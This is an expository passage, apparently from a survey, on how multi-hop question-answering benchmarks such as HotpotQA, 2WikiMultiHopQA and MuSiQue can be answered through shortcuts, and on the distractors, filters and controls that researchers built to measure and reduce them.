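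For comparison questions, the order of the two supporting facts doesn't matter, so Barati and colleagues treat them as an unordered pair. The labels don't record which operation the question requires. The sentences that list the members of LostAlone and Guster would be the right ones for "Did they have the same number of members?", "Did LostAlone have more?" and "How many members did they have between them?" A system that picks those sentences has found the facts, but the labels can't show whether it added the numbers, compared them or did neither.

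The labels are also incomplete. Sentence 8 in the Mother Love Bone example says the album came out a few months after Wood's death, which helps confirm that he died before the release. The worker didn't mark it, so the program in the worked example lost precision for choosing it. *CURATOR* addresses this by training with three labels instead of two: positive, verified negative and uncertain. An unmarked sentence counts as negative only if there is further reason to treat it as irrelevant.

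A marked sentence may also be unnecessary for answering the question. According to the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's singer later joined Mother Love Bone and had died in 1990. The paragraph mentions no other member of Mother Love Bone who died. A reader could reasonably guess "Malfunkshun" from this paragraph alone, even though the worker marked three sentences in the other paragraph.

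Barati and colleagues separate the chain of evidence that a worker marked from the chain that a question really requires. To estimate whether a given model needs the evidence for hop $h$, they propose the difference

$$N_h = [\text{right with all marked sentences}] - [\text{right without those for hop } h],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't. A value of 1 means that the model lost the right answer when it lost that evidence. A value of 0 is harder to read, because the model might have known the missing fact already or guessed the answer. The measure is therefore more informative as an average over many questions than for a single one.

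Another limit is that a system can find the right sentences without connecting them. *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA* (Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues, 2020) describes QUARK, a system built on BERT, a language model from 2018. QUARK first scores each sentence using only the question and the sentence's own paragraph. It then gives the best sentences from all the paragraphs to a second model, which reads them together and produces an answer. Finally, it scores every sentence again with the answer attached to the question, and outputs the highest-scoring set that spans exactly two paragraphs.

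In the distractor setting, a question comes with about 41 sentences on average. For 90% of the questions, QUARK's five top-ranked sentences included every marked sentence. Its final sentence F1 was 86.97, within half a point of the best earlier system built on BERT, which used a network designed to connect people, sentences and paragraphs across articles. QUARK's final step is arguably not fully independent, because it uses an answer from a model that has read several paragraphs at once. Without that answer, QUARK still scored 85.35.

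QUARK's results again show how separate answering a question is from finding its supporting sentences. QUARK chose exactly the right sentences for 65.9% of the questions it answered correctly and 50.9% of those it got wrong. Groeneveld and colleagues conclude that finding the evidence in HotpotQA isn't itself a multi-hop problem.

Trivedi and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They gave XLNet, a 2019 language model, two copies of each question's paragraphs, each with a different gold paragraph removed. The model chose supporting facts in each copy separately, and the researchers merged the two lists. It could never use one gold paragraph to find the other, but after training on such copies it still reached 91.2 F1 for choosing paragraphs and 75.7 for choosing sentences. XLNet also beat the 2018 baseline by 14 points on a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs,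 but the researchers estimate that only 3 of those points came from better reasoning across facts.

These results cast doubt on the labels mostly for bridge questions, since looking up each fact separately is the sensible way to answer a comparison question. A high sentence score on a comparison question shows that the system found the facts, but not whether it compared them correctly.

### Recording the steps instead of the sentences

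Two later datasets were meant to record more of the reasoning. Inoue and colleagues paid workers to write out the steps for answering HotpotQA questions as short statements, each linking two things with a verb phrase, such as "Andrew Wood is a member of Mother Love Bone". A qualifying test cut 256 applicants to 45. The dataset has 4,588 questions with three sets of steps each. Other workers saw only the question and a set of steps, and for 95.2% of the sets, a majority judged the question answerable.

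The results suggest that finding the supporting sentences and stating the reasoning steps are different skills. A simple rule that extracted the main statement from each marked sentence scored 55.4 F1 against the workers' steps, while people writing their own steps scored 75.6. The rule was given the right sentences, but it missed steps that no sentence states outright and included statements that were true but irrelevant.

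*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* takes its reasoning steps from Wikidata, a database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each question in its dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, comes with marked sentences and with triples of the form (subject, property, value). For a question asking for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, the triples are (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). The value in the first triple is the subject of the second, so the triples show how the facts connect, which a pair of marked sentences does not. The joint score has three factors instead of two, so a program must get the answer, the sentences and the triples right.

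A version of the 2018 baseline scored 65.26 F1 on the sentences and only 14.94 on the triples. On a sample of 100 questions, people averaged 92.63 on the sentences and 75.63 on the triples. Some of the difficulty with triples comes from the scoring, since Wikidata may list several names for a person and only one counts as correct. Even so, the baseline trailed people by about 61 points on triples and 27 on sentences, so its good sentence score hid a large weakness in stating the relations.

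Triples help less with comparison questions. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" has one triple for each man's date of birth, and "Who was born last?" would have the same two. The instruction to pick the earlier or later date appears only in the question, so a program could produce both triples correctly and still choose the wrong man.

### Checking written reasoning hop by hop

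Researchers can also check the reasoning that language models write out. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, sampled 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions designed to resist shortcuts. They collected 1,440 answers, with reasoning, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They kept 1,080 of these answers after dropping questions whose supplied text lacked the answer.

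They then read the reasoning and counted its hops, one for each new document the model used. They compared this count with the number of hops the question needs and put each answer into one of seven categories:

| Hops in the model's reasoning | Categories |
|---|---|
| As many as needed | Fully correct hops; partially correct hops |
| Fewer than needed | Fully correct hops; partially correct hops |
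| More than needed | Early irrelevance (extra hops before or among the needed ones); trailing irrelevance (extra hops after them) |
| Any number | Question misinterpretation |

They also noted whether the reasoning covered all the necessary documents and whether it showed what they call overthinking, such as adding useless details from a relevant document or checking the same point more than twice. On HotpotQA, 12.0% to 41.3% of answers showed overthinking, depending on the model.

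On comparison questions, which came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, 50–68% of the answers had the right number of hops with every hop correct. Yadav and colleagues report early or trailing irrelevance in 25–45%. Their wording makes this a share of the errors, but the figures add up much better as a share of all answers. If so, in nearly all the imperfect answers the models looked up both of the things being compared but added needless hops.

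They attribute the extra hops to the symmetrical wording of comparison questions, which they say encourages a model to explore both options even when one is enough. This doesn't fit their own definition very well, because reading about both options takes two hops, the number a HotpotQA comparison is supposed to need. An answer with extra hops must have used at least one other document. Their explanation also doesn't account for how well the models did on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that compare, for example, the nationalities of two films' directors. Those questions are just as symmetrical and need four documents, yet 94–100% of the answers had fully correct hops. The distractors may matter more than the wording, though the study didn't test this.

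The figures for comparison questions are also rough. The study's HotpotQA percentages all fit a total of 75 answers per model, only some of them to comparison questions. The models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. The categories describe which documents a model used, so they are little better than the sentence labels at catching a failed comparison. An earlier version of the scheme had a separate category for answers with correct hops and a wrong conclusion, such as finding both birth dates and then picking the wrong person. The final version merges this category into "fully correct hops" and records separately whether the answer was right. The results relate right and wrong answers to reasoning errors for each dataset, but do not separate out comparison questions.

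Reading reasoning by hand is slow, at about four minutes for a MuSiQue answer. Yadav and colleagues therefore tried having another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, do the sorting. It first listed the hops in each answer and then chose a category, using the same guidelines as the human readers. This was about twenty times faster. Its agreement with the human readers varied with the dataset and with the model that wrote the reasoning:

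| Dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.5–92.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.3–76.0% |
| MuSiQue | 46.6–78.3% |

The HotpotQA figure is less impressive than it looks, because the human readers put many answers in the same category. On comparison questions, a judge that labelled every answer "fully correct hops" would have agreed with the readers 50–68% of the time.

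## How bridge questions can be answered without joining two facts

The marked sentences and written steps show how a question's writer expected it to be answered, but a system may reach the answer another way. This can happen with bridge questions because the answer is usually in only one of the two gold paragraphs. In a sample of 700 HotpotQA questions, *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) found 502 where the answer text appeared in exactly one gold paragraph. A system that can identify that paragraph without knowing the bridge entity can skip the other.

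In 2019 several research groups tried to measure how often models could answer bridge questions without joining two facts. Their models and scores are long out of date, as are those from follow-up studies over the next two years. The findings about the questions still matter, because researchers test new systems on the same questions.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that cannot join facts from two paragraphs, because it reads each of the ten paragraphs separately. Given the question and one paragraph, it returns a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. Its final answer is the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score.

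This single-paragraph model scored 67.08 F1 on the development set in the distractor setting. The best systems on the leaderboard at the time, many of them designed for multi-hop reasoning, scored just under 70 on the hidden test set. The 67.08 includes comparison questions, on which the model did worse. Its F1 on bridge questions alone, calculated from its overall and comparison scores, was about 69.

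People can also answer bridge questions without joining two facts. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Those who had all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. A different group, who had every paragraph except the gold one that doesn't contain the answer, scored 82.06. Removing half of the intended evidence lowered the score by only about 5 points, though some of the second group may already have known the missing fact.

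Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without access to any of the others. The sentence it ranked highest contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a sentence picked at random. One question asks for the city where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But one sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, and it shares so many words with the question that a model can find it directly. The 57.2% is a generous measure of how many questions can be answered this way, since finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

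Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model given only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, compared with 70.01% for a model that also had the paragraphs. The correct answer was often easy to pick out because many of the random names were the wrong type of answer for the question. The result shows a weakness in multiple-choice versions of the dataset more than in the original, in which a system has to find the answer in the text.

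### Why one paragraph is often enough

To find out what makes the shortcut possible, Min and colleagues read 100 bridge questions together with their ten paragraphs:

| Kind | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. Several paragraphs describe universities |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position |
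| Redundant evidence | 26 | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
| One hop as written | 8 | The release date of a Poison album |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4 | |

The 8 questions in the fourth row are close to Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6%. Min and colleagues also counted questions that a reader can answer while ignoring part of the wording, and questions where only one answer in the ten paragraphs fits. The second kind, questions with weak distractors, may need both hops in the full wiki setting, since Wikipedia has many actresses who held government positions.

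The bonobo question, which asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects, shows how weak distractors arise. Its eight distractors cover a disused quarry and a fossil site in France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and various islands and parks in the French Caribbean. All eight contain the words "réserve naturelle", which is presumably why the search program picked them. They could mislead someone looking for the reserve, but none is a plausible alternative to the bonobo paragraph, since the closest any of them comes to describing an animal is a remark that goats are the only inhabitants of one island.

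This is probably common with bridge questions. Their wording describes the first hop in detail but does not name the bridge entity, so a search on that wording tends to return paragraphs that resemble the first gold paragraph. A reader who skips to the second hop then has only one sensible candidate.

Min and colleagues also tested how much of the question their model needed. They cut each question down to five words, starting with its question word, which leaves "What is the former name" in the bonobo case. The single-paragraph model's F1 fell by only 15 points, to 52.13. Those five words match the phrase "formerly called" in the right paragraph, although they don't mention a reserve or an animal.

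A single-paragraph model should fail on most of the 27 questions that need both hops. It could still get some of them right by guessing among two or three universities. Min and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Guessing may also partly explain why the students did so well with nine paragraphs.

### Harder distractors

If weak distractors cause the problem, better ones might solve it. For each question, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia introductions that best matched its wording and kept the eight that the single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. Under 10% of these new distractors were also in the original set. In a second version, they first removed candidates that described a different type of thing from the gold paragraphs, so a question about a person would come with distractors about people.

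| Distractors in the test | F1 after training on the original distractors | F1 after training on the harder distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Harder | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Harder, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The harder distractors fixed less of the problem than the fall in F1 from 67.08 to 46.84 suggests. When Min and colleagues trained the same kind of model on questions with these distractors, its F1 rose again to 60.10. The retrained model still processed each paragraph alone, so it had not learned to join facts and must have learned new cues that worked in the new test. Most of the 20-point fall therefore came from the mismatch between the training and test paragraphs, and only about 7 points of it remained after retraining.

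A fair check of a repaired test has to include training a single-paragraph model on it. Without that step, Min and colleagues would have concluded that their new distractors forced a model to use both paragraphs. Changing the distractors also cannot fix the 34 questions in their sample that have redundant evidence or need only one hop as written.

Adding many more distractors didn't solve the problem. When the single-paragraph model got 500 paragraphs from a search of Wikipedia, it scored 39.12 F1, but adding the gold paragraphs raised this to 53.12. Much of its weakness in the full wiki setting therefore came from the search missing the right paragraphs. The search has trouble because the question doesn't name the bridge entity, which is also what makes the shortcut attractive. *Verification Without Sufficiency* measures how well a standard similarity score separates each gold paragraph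 from the distractors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On 543 bridge questions, the score was 0.927 for the paragraph that leads to the bridge entity and 0.796 for the one with the answer. So the first hop is more useful to a system that must find its own paragraphs than to one that is given ten.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One of these questions asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. Only one paragraph mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer, World's Best Goalkeeper, without learning who the father is. To block such shortcuts, they wrote distractor paragraphs instead of searching for existing ones.

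Their program copies the paragraph that contains the answer and makes three changes:

1. It swaps the answer for something similar, such as "Defender" for "Goalkeeper" or "Delhi" for "Mumbai".
2. It replaces the paragraph's title, and any mention of the other gold paragraph's title, with titles from elsewhere in the dataset. This breaks the link to the first hop, so the false answer doesn't become a second correct one.
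3. It adds another paragraph that mentions the new title, since otherwise a model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else.

Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the resulting examples and found none in which a false paragraph contradicted the right answer. On these examples, a version of the 2018 baseline trained without supporting-fact labels scored 26.67 EM, down from 42.32 on the original ones. In 96.3% of the new errors, its answer came at least partly from a false paragraph. After training on such paragraphs, it scored 37.65.

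This baseline received all its paragraphs at once, so unlike the single-paragraph model, it could in principle have learned to use both facts during retraining. That makes its recovery harder to interpret. Training with the supporting-fact labels raised its score on the harder test from 26.67 to 34.00, even without retraining on false paragraphs. A model that has learned to mark both gold paragraphs is apparently less easily misled by a false copy of one of them.

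### Whether models skip a fact or only could

A single-paragraph model can show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given both paragraphs uses it. Trivedi and colleagues tried to measure whether models do this with a test for what they call disconnected reasoning, in which a model assesses the two facts separately and never uses one to select or interpret the other. In their example, the question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A model can find India by looking for any sentence about a country gaining independence, without checking the year.

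As in the experiment on supporting facts, the model gets two copies of each question, each missing a different gold paragraph. The more confident of its two answers counts as its answer by disconnected reasoning. For each question, the researchers take the lower of the score for this answer and the model's ordinary score. The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's overall score that it could have got without connecting the facts. XLNet's ordinary answer F1 was 71.9, and disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of that, leaving 17.5 points for combining facts. The much weaker 2018 baseline had about as many points left, so here too most of the apparent progress came from shortcuts.

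This reading is open to doubt, because the test measures what a model does when one gold paragraph is missing, and the model may behave differently when it has both. The students in the study by Min and colleagues scored 82.06 with one gold paragraph and 87.37 with two. By the same measure, nearly all of their score would count as disconnected reasoning, yet the students who had all ten paragraphs may well have read both gold ones and checked that they fitted together. The 54.4 points are best taken as an upper limit on what XLNet got through shortcuts.

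Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a harder test in which the model must judge whether it has enough information. Each question comes in three versions, one with both gold paragraphs and two that each lack one of them. The model gets credit only if it recognises which version is sufficient and which two are not. A model that ignores the first hop will not notice when it is missing. When trained to use disconnected reasoning, XLNet reached an answer F1 of at most 59.8 on the original dataset and 40.7 on this test. On a stricter measure that also counts supporting sentences, it reached 36 on this test, 47 on a version of the dataset with Jiang and Bansal's false paragraphs, and 33 when the researchers combined the two methods.

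Another way to test whether a model follows the steps is to ask about each one. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, split 1,000 bridge questions into two single-hop questions each and checked the results by hand. One original question was what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A model correctly answered 1999. When asked which film this was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the band's name.

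Tang and colleagues tested three leading systems of the time. Depending on the system, at least one of the two sub-questions was missed for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions answered correctly. Exact-match scoring inflates these figures, since it counts "City of Angels" as wrong if the reference adds "(film)". When close matches were accepted, the rates were 38% to 49%.

Shortcuts can explain only some of these failures. A system taking a shortcut would miss the first sub-question and get the second right, which happened in 30% to 33% of the correct answers under exact match. In the other failures, the system missed the second sub-question, even though it has the same answer as the original question and names the bridge entity. Skipping the first hop can't explain why a system would get the harder question right and the easier one wrong. These systems had trained on long two-hop questions,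 so the short ones may have been unfamiliar.

### Building questions that need both hops

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), who had earlier measured disconnected reasoning, built the *MuSiQue* dataset to try to prevent it. They explain why longer chains give little protection against shortcuts. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability $p$, so that it completes a chain of $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$. If it can answer the last hop without the earlier ones, that shortcut succeeds with some probability $r$ however long the chain is. With $p = 0.9$, following the chain succeeds at most 81% of the time for two hops and 66% for four. A shortcut that works 70% of the time is therefore worse than following the chain on a two-hop question and better on a four-hop one. The dataset is meant to make $r$ smaller than $p^k$.

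HotpotQA's workers started with two paragraphs and wrote a two-hop question about them. Trivedi and colleagues instead started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and his name appears in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

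They kept a pair only if it passed two checks with a trained question-answering model. The first hid the bridge entity from the second question, which turns it into something like "Who succeeded [hidden]?", and gave the model ten paragraphs, including the right one. If the model still found the answer, the second question didn't depend on the first, and they dropped the pair. The other check gave the model the first question without any paragraphs, and they dropped the pair if it could answer from memory. Written out, with $M$ for the model, $C$ for the paragraphs and $\varnothing$ for none, a pair had to satisfy

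$$M(q_2 \text{ with } a_1 \text{ hidden},\, C) \neq a_2 \quad\text{and}\quad M(q_1, \varnothing) \neq a_1.$$

In practice they set thresholds on the F1 of the model's answers, because an answer can be partly right. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, so nearly three quarters of the ready-made pairs would have allowed the shortcut, even though nobody had written the questions with shortcuts in mind.

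The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of up to four hops, and paid workers to phrase each as a natural question. They split the questions into training and test sets that shared no single-hop question, answer or paragraph. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors among them are now taken from those that answer other single-hop questions in the collection.

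That last change matters because a model can recognise HotpotQA's gold paragraphs without seeing the question. Given only a question's ten paragraphs, one model picked out the gold ones with an F1 of 67.6. One likely reason is that the bridge entities came from a hand-picked set of popular pages, while the distractors came from all of Wikipedia. The same model scored 66.4 on a version of MuSiQue with distractors from all of Wikipedia, and 0.0 on the final version. Min and colleagues also drew their harder distractors from all of Wikipedia, so a similar cue may have helped their model to recover.

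For a fair comparison, the researchers trained their models on 20,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives answer F1:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Best score by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Model with the question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

2WikiMultiHopQA is hardly better than HotpotQA at preventing these shortcuts. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* found that a single-hop model's F1 was 8.7 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA, and took this as a sign that many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need several hops. But in this test the drop was under 5 points. The filter accounts for much of MuSiQue's advantage, since the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 on a version built without it. Carefully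 separating the training and test questions mattered even more, since the same model reached 85.1 with an ordinary random split.

MuSiQue reduces these shortcuts but does not eliminate them. If every question needed two paragraphs, a model that reads only one should score close to zero, but it scored 32.0. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the filter with models trained on the finished dataset, it would have rejected 21% of the second questions that had passed. The filter can remove only the shortcuts its model finds, so a stronger model may find others. A companion version pairs each question with an unanswerable one, for which the paragraphs lack the answer to one hop, and gives credit only if a model tells the two apart. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version, but the models that could read several paragraphs also lost 14 to 17 points.

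### Repetitions with large language models

Large language models are a different case because most researchers test them without training them on HotpotQA first. They can't have learned the habits of its workers that way, although they may have met the questions elsewhere in their training text. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated several of the older tests with such models:

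- With the first gold paragraph missing, Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, scored 44.2 F1, against 68.7 on a somewhat smaller set of complete questions.
- On Tang and colleagues' sub-questions, about a fifth of its correct answers came with a missed sub-question. For a quarter of all questions, it answered both sub-questions correctly and the whole question wrongly, which is a failure to join facts that it had.
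- Jiang and Bansal's false paragraphs had no effect. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 without them and 51.7 with them, and two larger models barely changed either.

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that large language models are less prone to simple word matching and need subtler tests, so they built complete false reasoning chains. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real arena has 3,677 seats. The researchers had GPT-4 write one paragraph in which the team plays its *playoff* games at a Maple Leaf Arena, and another that gives this arena 4,500 seats. The false chain has both hops and an answer of the right type, and only the word "home" in the question rules it out.

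When these false paragraphs replaced some of the distractors, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest version, which had four false paragraphs. People had little trouble in a user study. The test measures attention to detail as well as joining, because a model that follows the false chain to the end has joined two facts but started from the wrong one. Connected false paragraphs lowered most models' scores more than unconnected ones did, which suggests that these models were following chains to some extent and not just matching the last hop.

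Later work has applied the missing-paragraph test to datasets with fewer shortcuts. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) deleted the first-hop document from MuSiQue questions and tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Flan-T5 families. Accuracy fell but stayed fairly high. The models may have learned some of the missing facts in training, because MuSiQue's questions are about real people and places.

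*NeoQA* (2025) removes that possibility by using fictional news events generated by a program. Its multiple-choice questions include the option "Unanswerable", which is correct when a piece of evidence is missing. When only the evidence for the bridge entity was missing, most of the models' errors were shortcuts, in which they chose the answer that would have been correct with complete evidence. When the evidence for the answer itself was missing, they mostly picked another wrong option. Nearly all the models were more likely to miss that the bridge evidence was gone on questions they answered correctly with complete evidence.

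Memory can also be ruled out by editing facts, as Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) did in *CRiT-QA*. They used a language model to replace every intermediate and final answer in MuSiQue's chains with an invented one and to rewrite the paragraphs to match. They then added one false chain for each hop, branching off at that hop and using names of the right type. The table shows exact match for the strongest model they tested and for a small open one:

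| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Edited gold paragraphs | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Edited gold paragraphs and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the paper's main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 44.27 on the full version. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about four fifths of its score after the edits, so most of its success on the original questions didn't depend on remembered facts. The small model kept a little over half. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably lost 8 points partly because it could no longer rely on memory and partly because the rewritten paragraphs had flaws.

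The false chains lowered its score by only 3 more points, but this is weak evidence that it joins two facts. The relations in the false chains differ in meaning from those in the true one, so a model may be able to reject them by matching the last relation in the question to a single paragraph. Yun and colleagues give an example of this kind of matching in a question about the county where the racing driver Mark Dismore was born. A model answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph that describes the city of Greenfield as that county's seat. When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

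## Which comparison questions need both facts

Comparison questions have a different weakness from bridge questions. The question names the two candidates or asks for yes or no, so a reader only has to choose between two answers. Whether one article is enough depends on what the question asks, and Min and colleagues wrote rules that sort comparison questions on this basis.

### Ten operations in three classes

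Their program first uses name-recognition software to find the two things being compared. It then assigns the question one of ten operations, largely by its wording. Words such as "later", "larger" and "younger" indicate the greater value, and words such as "first", "older" and "smaller" indicate the smaller one. "Younger" indicates the greater value because the program treats dates as numbers, and a younger person has a later date of birth. The program sorts questions without such words by whether they ask which of the two has a property, what the two have in common, or whether something is true of both, true of either, or the same for each.

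| Class | Operations | Example | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both articles | Is greater, is smaller, which is greater, which is smaller | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 45% | 54.46 |
| Depends on what the first article says | And, or, is equal, not equal | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 36% | 56.16 |
| Needs one article | Which is true, intersection | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 17% | 70.54 |

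The rules could not sort the other 2%. The last column gives the score of the BERT model that reads each paragraph separately.

A reader needs both birth dates to be sure who was born first. In the question about magazines, a reader who learns that Hot Rod isn't a magazine can answer "no" at once, but a reader who learns that it is one still needs the second fact. Roth's article alone answers the question about England, so that question has the same flaw as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?"

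Some operations seem to be in the wrong class. "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" always needs both men's nationalities, although the rules class it as "is equal", a type that one article may settle. "Were Stanley Kubrick and Elio Petri from different countries?", a HotpotQA question that *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) uses as an example, also needs both nationalities. These questions belong with the numerical ones. "Intersection" questions may also need both articles. If one article describes a singer and actor and the other an actor and director, a reader needs both to learn that the shared occupation is acting.

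The keywords also cause errors, so the shares are approximate. For example, "Did the same label release both bands' first albums?" would count as numerical because it contains "first". All four operations in the middle row produce yes/no questions, so the shares imply that at least 36% of comparison questions are yes/no. In the development set, only about 31% are. Either the rules mislabel some questions or the shares come from a different part of the dataset.

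### Why 54 is close to chance

Guessing at random between two possible answers scores about 50. F1 can be slightly higher, because a wrong name that shares a word with the right one earns partial credit. It can also be lower if the model returns neither candidate.

If 45% of the 1,487 comparison questions in the development set are numerical, there are about 670 of them, and coin-flip guesses would score between 46 and 54 about 95% of the time. The BERT model's 54.46 is at the upper edge of that range. Its 56.16 on the middle class of questions is slightly higher than chance would explain.

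The model scored 70.54 on questions that need only one article. That is well above chance but well below what a careful reader of one article could achieve, so the model missed many of the available shortcuts. Its scores on the other two classes may also understate how much one article reveals about the answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes this point about natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When a model that sees only part of the input fails, that rules out one specific flaw in the dataset, but others may remain.

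### How much a reader can guess from one article

Min and colleagues asked whether one article is enough to determine the answer. They didn't calculate how often a reader of one article would be right by making the best guess, though the calculation is short.

Suppose 100 questions have the form "Are both magazines?" The answer is "yes" for 50 of them, and in each of the other 50 exactly one of the two things is a magazine. For each question, a reader opens one of the two articles at random and answers "yes" if it describes a magazine and "no" otherwise.

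| Questions | What the reader finds | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 where the answer is yes | A magazine | yes | right |
| 25 where the answer is no | Something else | no | right |
| 25 where the answer is no | A magazine | yes | wrong |

The reader scores 75% without reading the second article. If a share $y$ of the answers is "yes", the same strategy has an accuracy of $(1+y)/2$, so it would score 85% on a dataset with 70% "yes" answers.

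Questions about which value is greater give away just as much. Suppose that the values are spread evenly over a range the reader knows, and rescale them so that the range runs from 0 to 1. A reader who sees the value $x$ should guess that it is the greater one if it is above one half. The chance that the unseen value is smaller is $x$, and the chance that it is larger is $1-x$, so the best guess is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The average over all values of $x$ is

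$$\int_0^1 \max(x,\,1-x)\,dx \;=\; 2\int_{1/2}^{1} x\,dx \;=\; \frac{3}{4}.$$

For example, if the birth years of the people in a set of questions were spread evenly between 1800 and 2000, 70.5% of them would be later than Conan Doyle's, which is 1859. A reader who has seen only his article and guesses that he was born first would therefore have a 70.5% chance of being right.

The 75% has a simpler explanation. Half the time, the two values fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, and the guess is right whichever article the reader opened. The other half of the time, they fall on the same side, and the guess is right for one article and wrong for the other. The values don't have to be evenly spread, because the same argument works with the median in place of the midpoint, provided the reader knows roughly where the median is and the two values are independent and never tie.

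Questions that ask whether two things are the same can be much harder to guess, but only if the answers are balanced carefully. Suppose the questions ask whether two people have the same nationality, and 60% of the people in the dataset are American while each of the others comes from a different country. Someone pairs people at random, then drops some of the "no" questions until half the answers are "yes". All the "yes" pairs are now two Americans, while three quarters of the "no" pairs contain one American and the rest contain none. A reader who opens only one article and answers "yes" for an American and "no" for anyone else gets every "yes" question right and five eighths of the "no" questions, or 81% overall. Preventing this requires balancing the answers for each nationality, not just across the whole dataset, so that half the questions about an American, and half of those about a Latvian,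 have the answer "yes".

A score of 75% on ordinary comparison questions is therefore compatible with reading one article each time.

### Matched pairs and a one-article control

A fair test has to remove this advantage and then check that it is gone. For numerical questions, the way to remove it is to pair things whose values are close. An example in 2WikiMultiHopQA compares the lives of Theodor Haecker, who died on 9 April 1945, and Harry Vaughan Watkins, who died on 16 May 1945. If the question were who died first, someone who saw only one of these dates could hardly tell whether the other was earlier or later.

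One can check whether a question needs both facts by giving the model one article at a time. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) does this with HotpotQA, and counts a model as reasoning without connecting the facts if it answers correctly from each article alone. On comparison questions this test needs a correction for guessing, because a model that picks randomly between two answers each time will be right both times on about a quarter of the questions.

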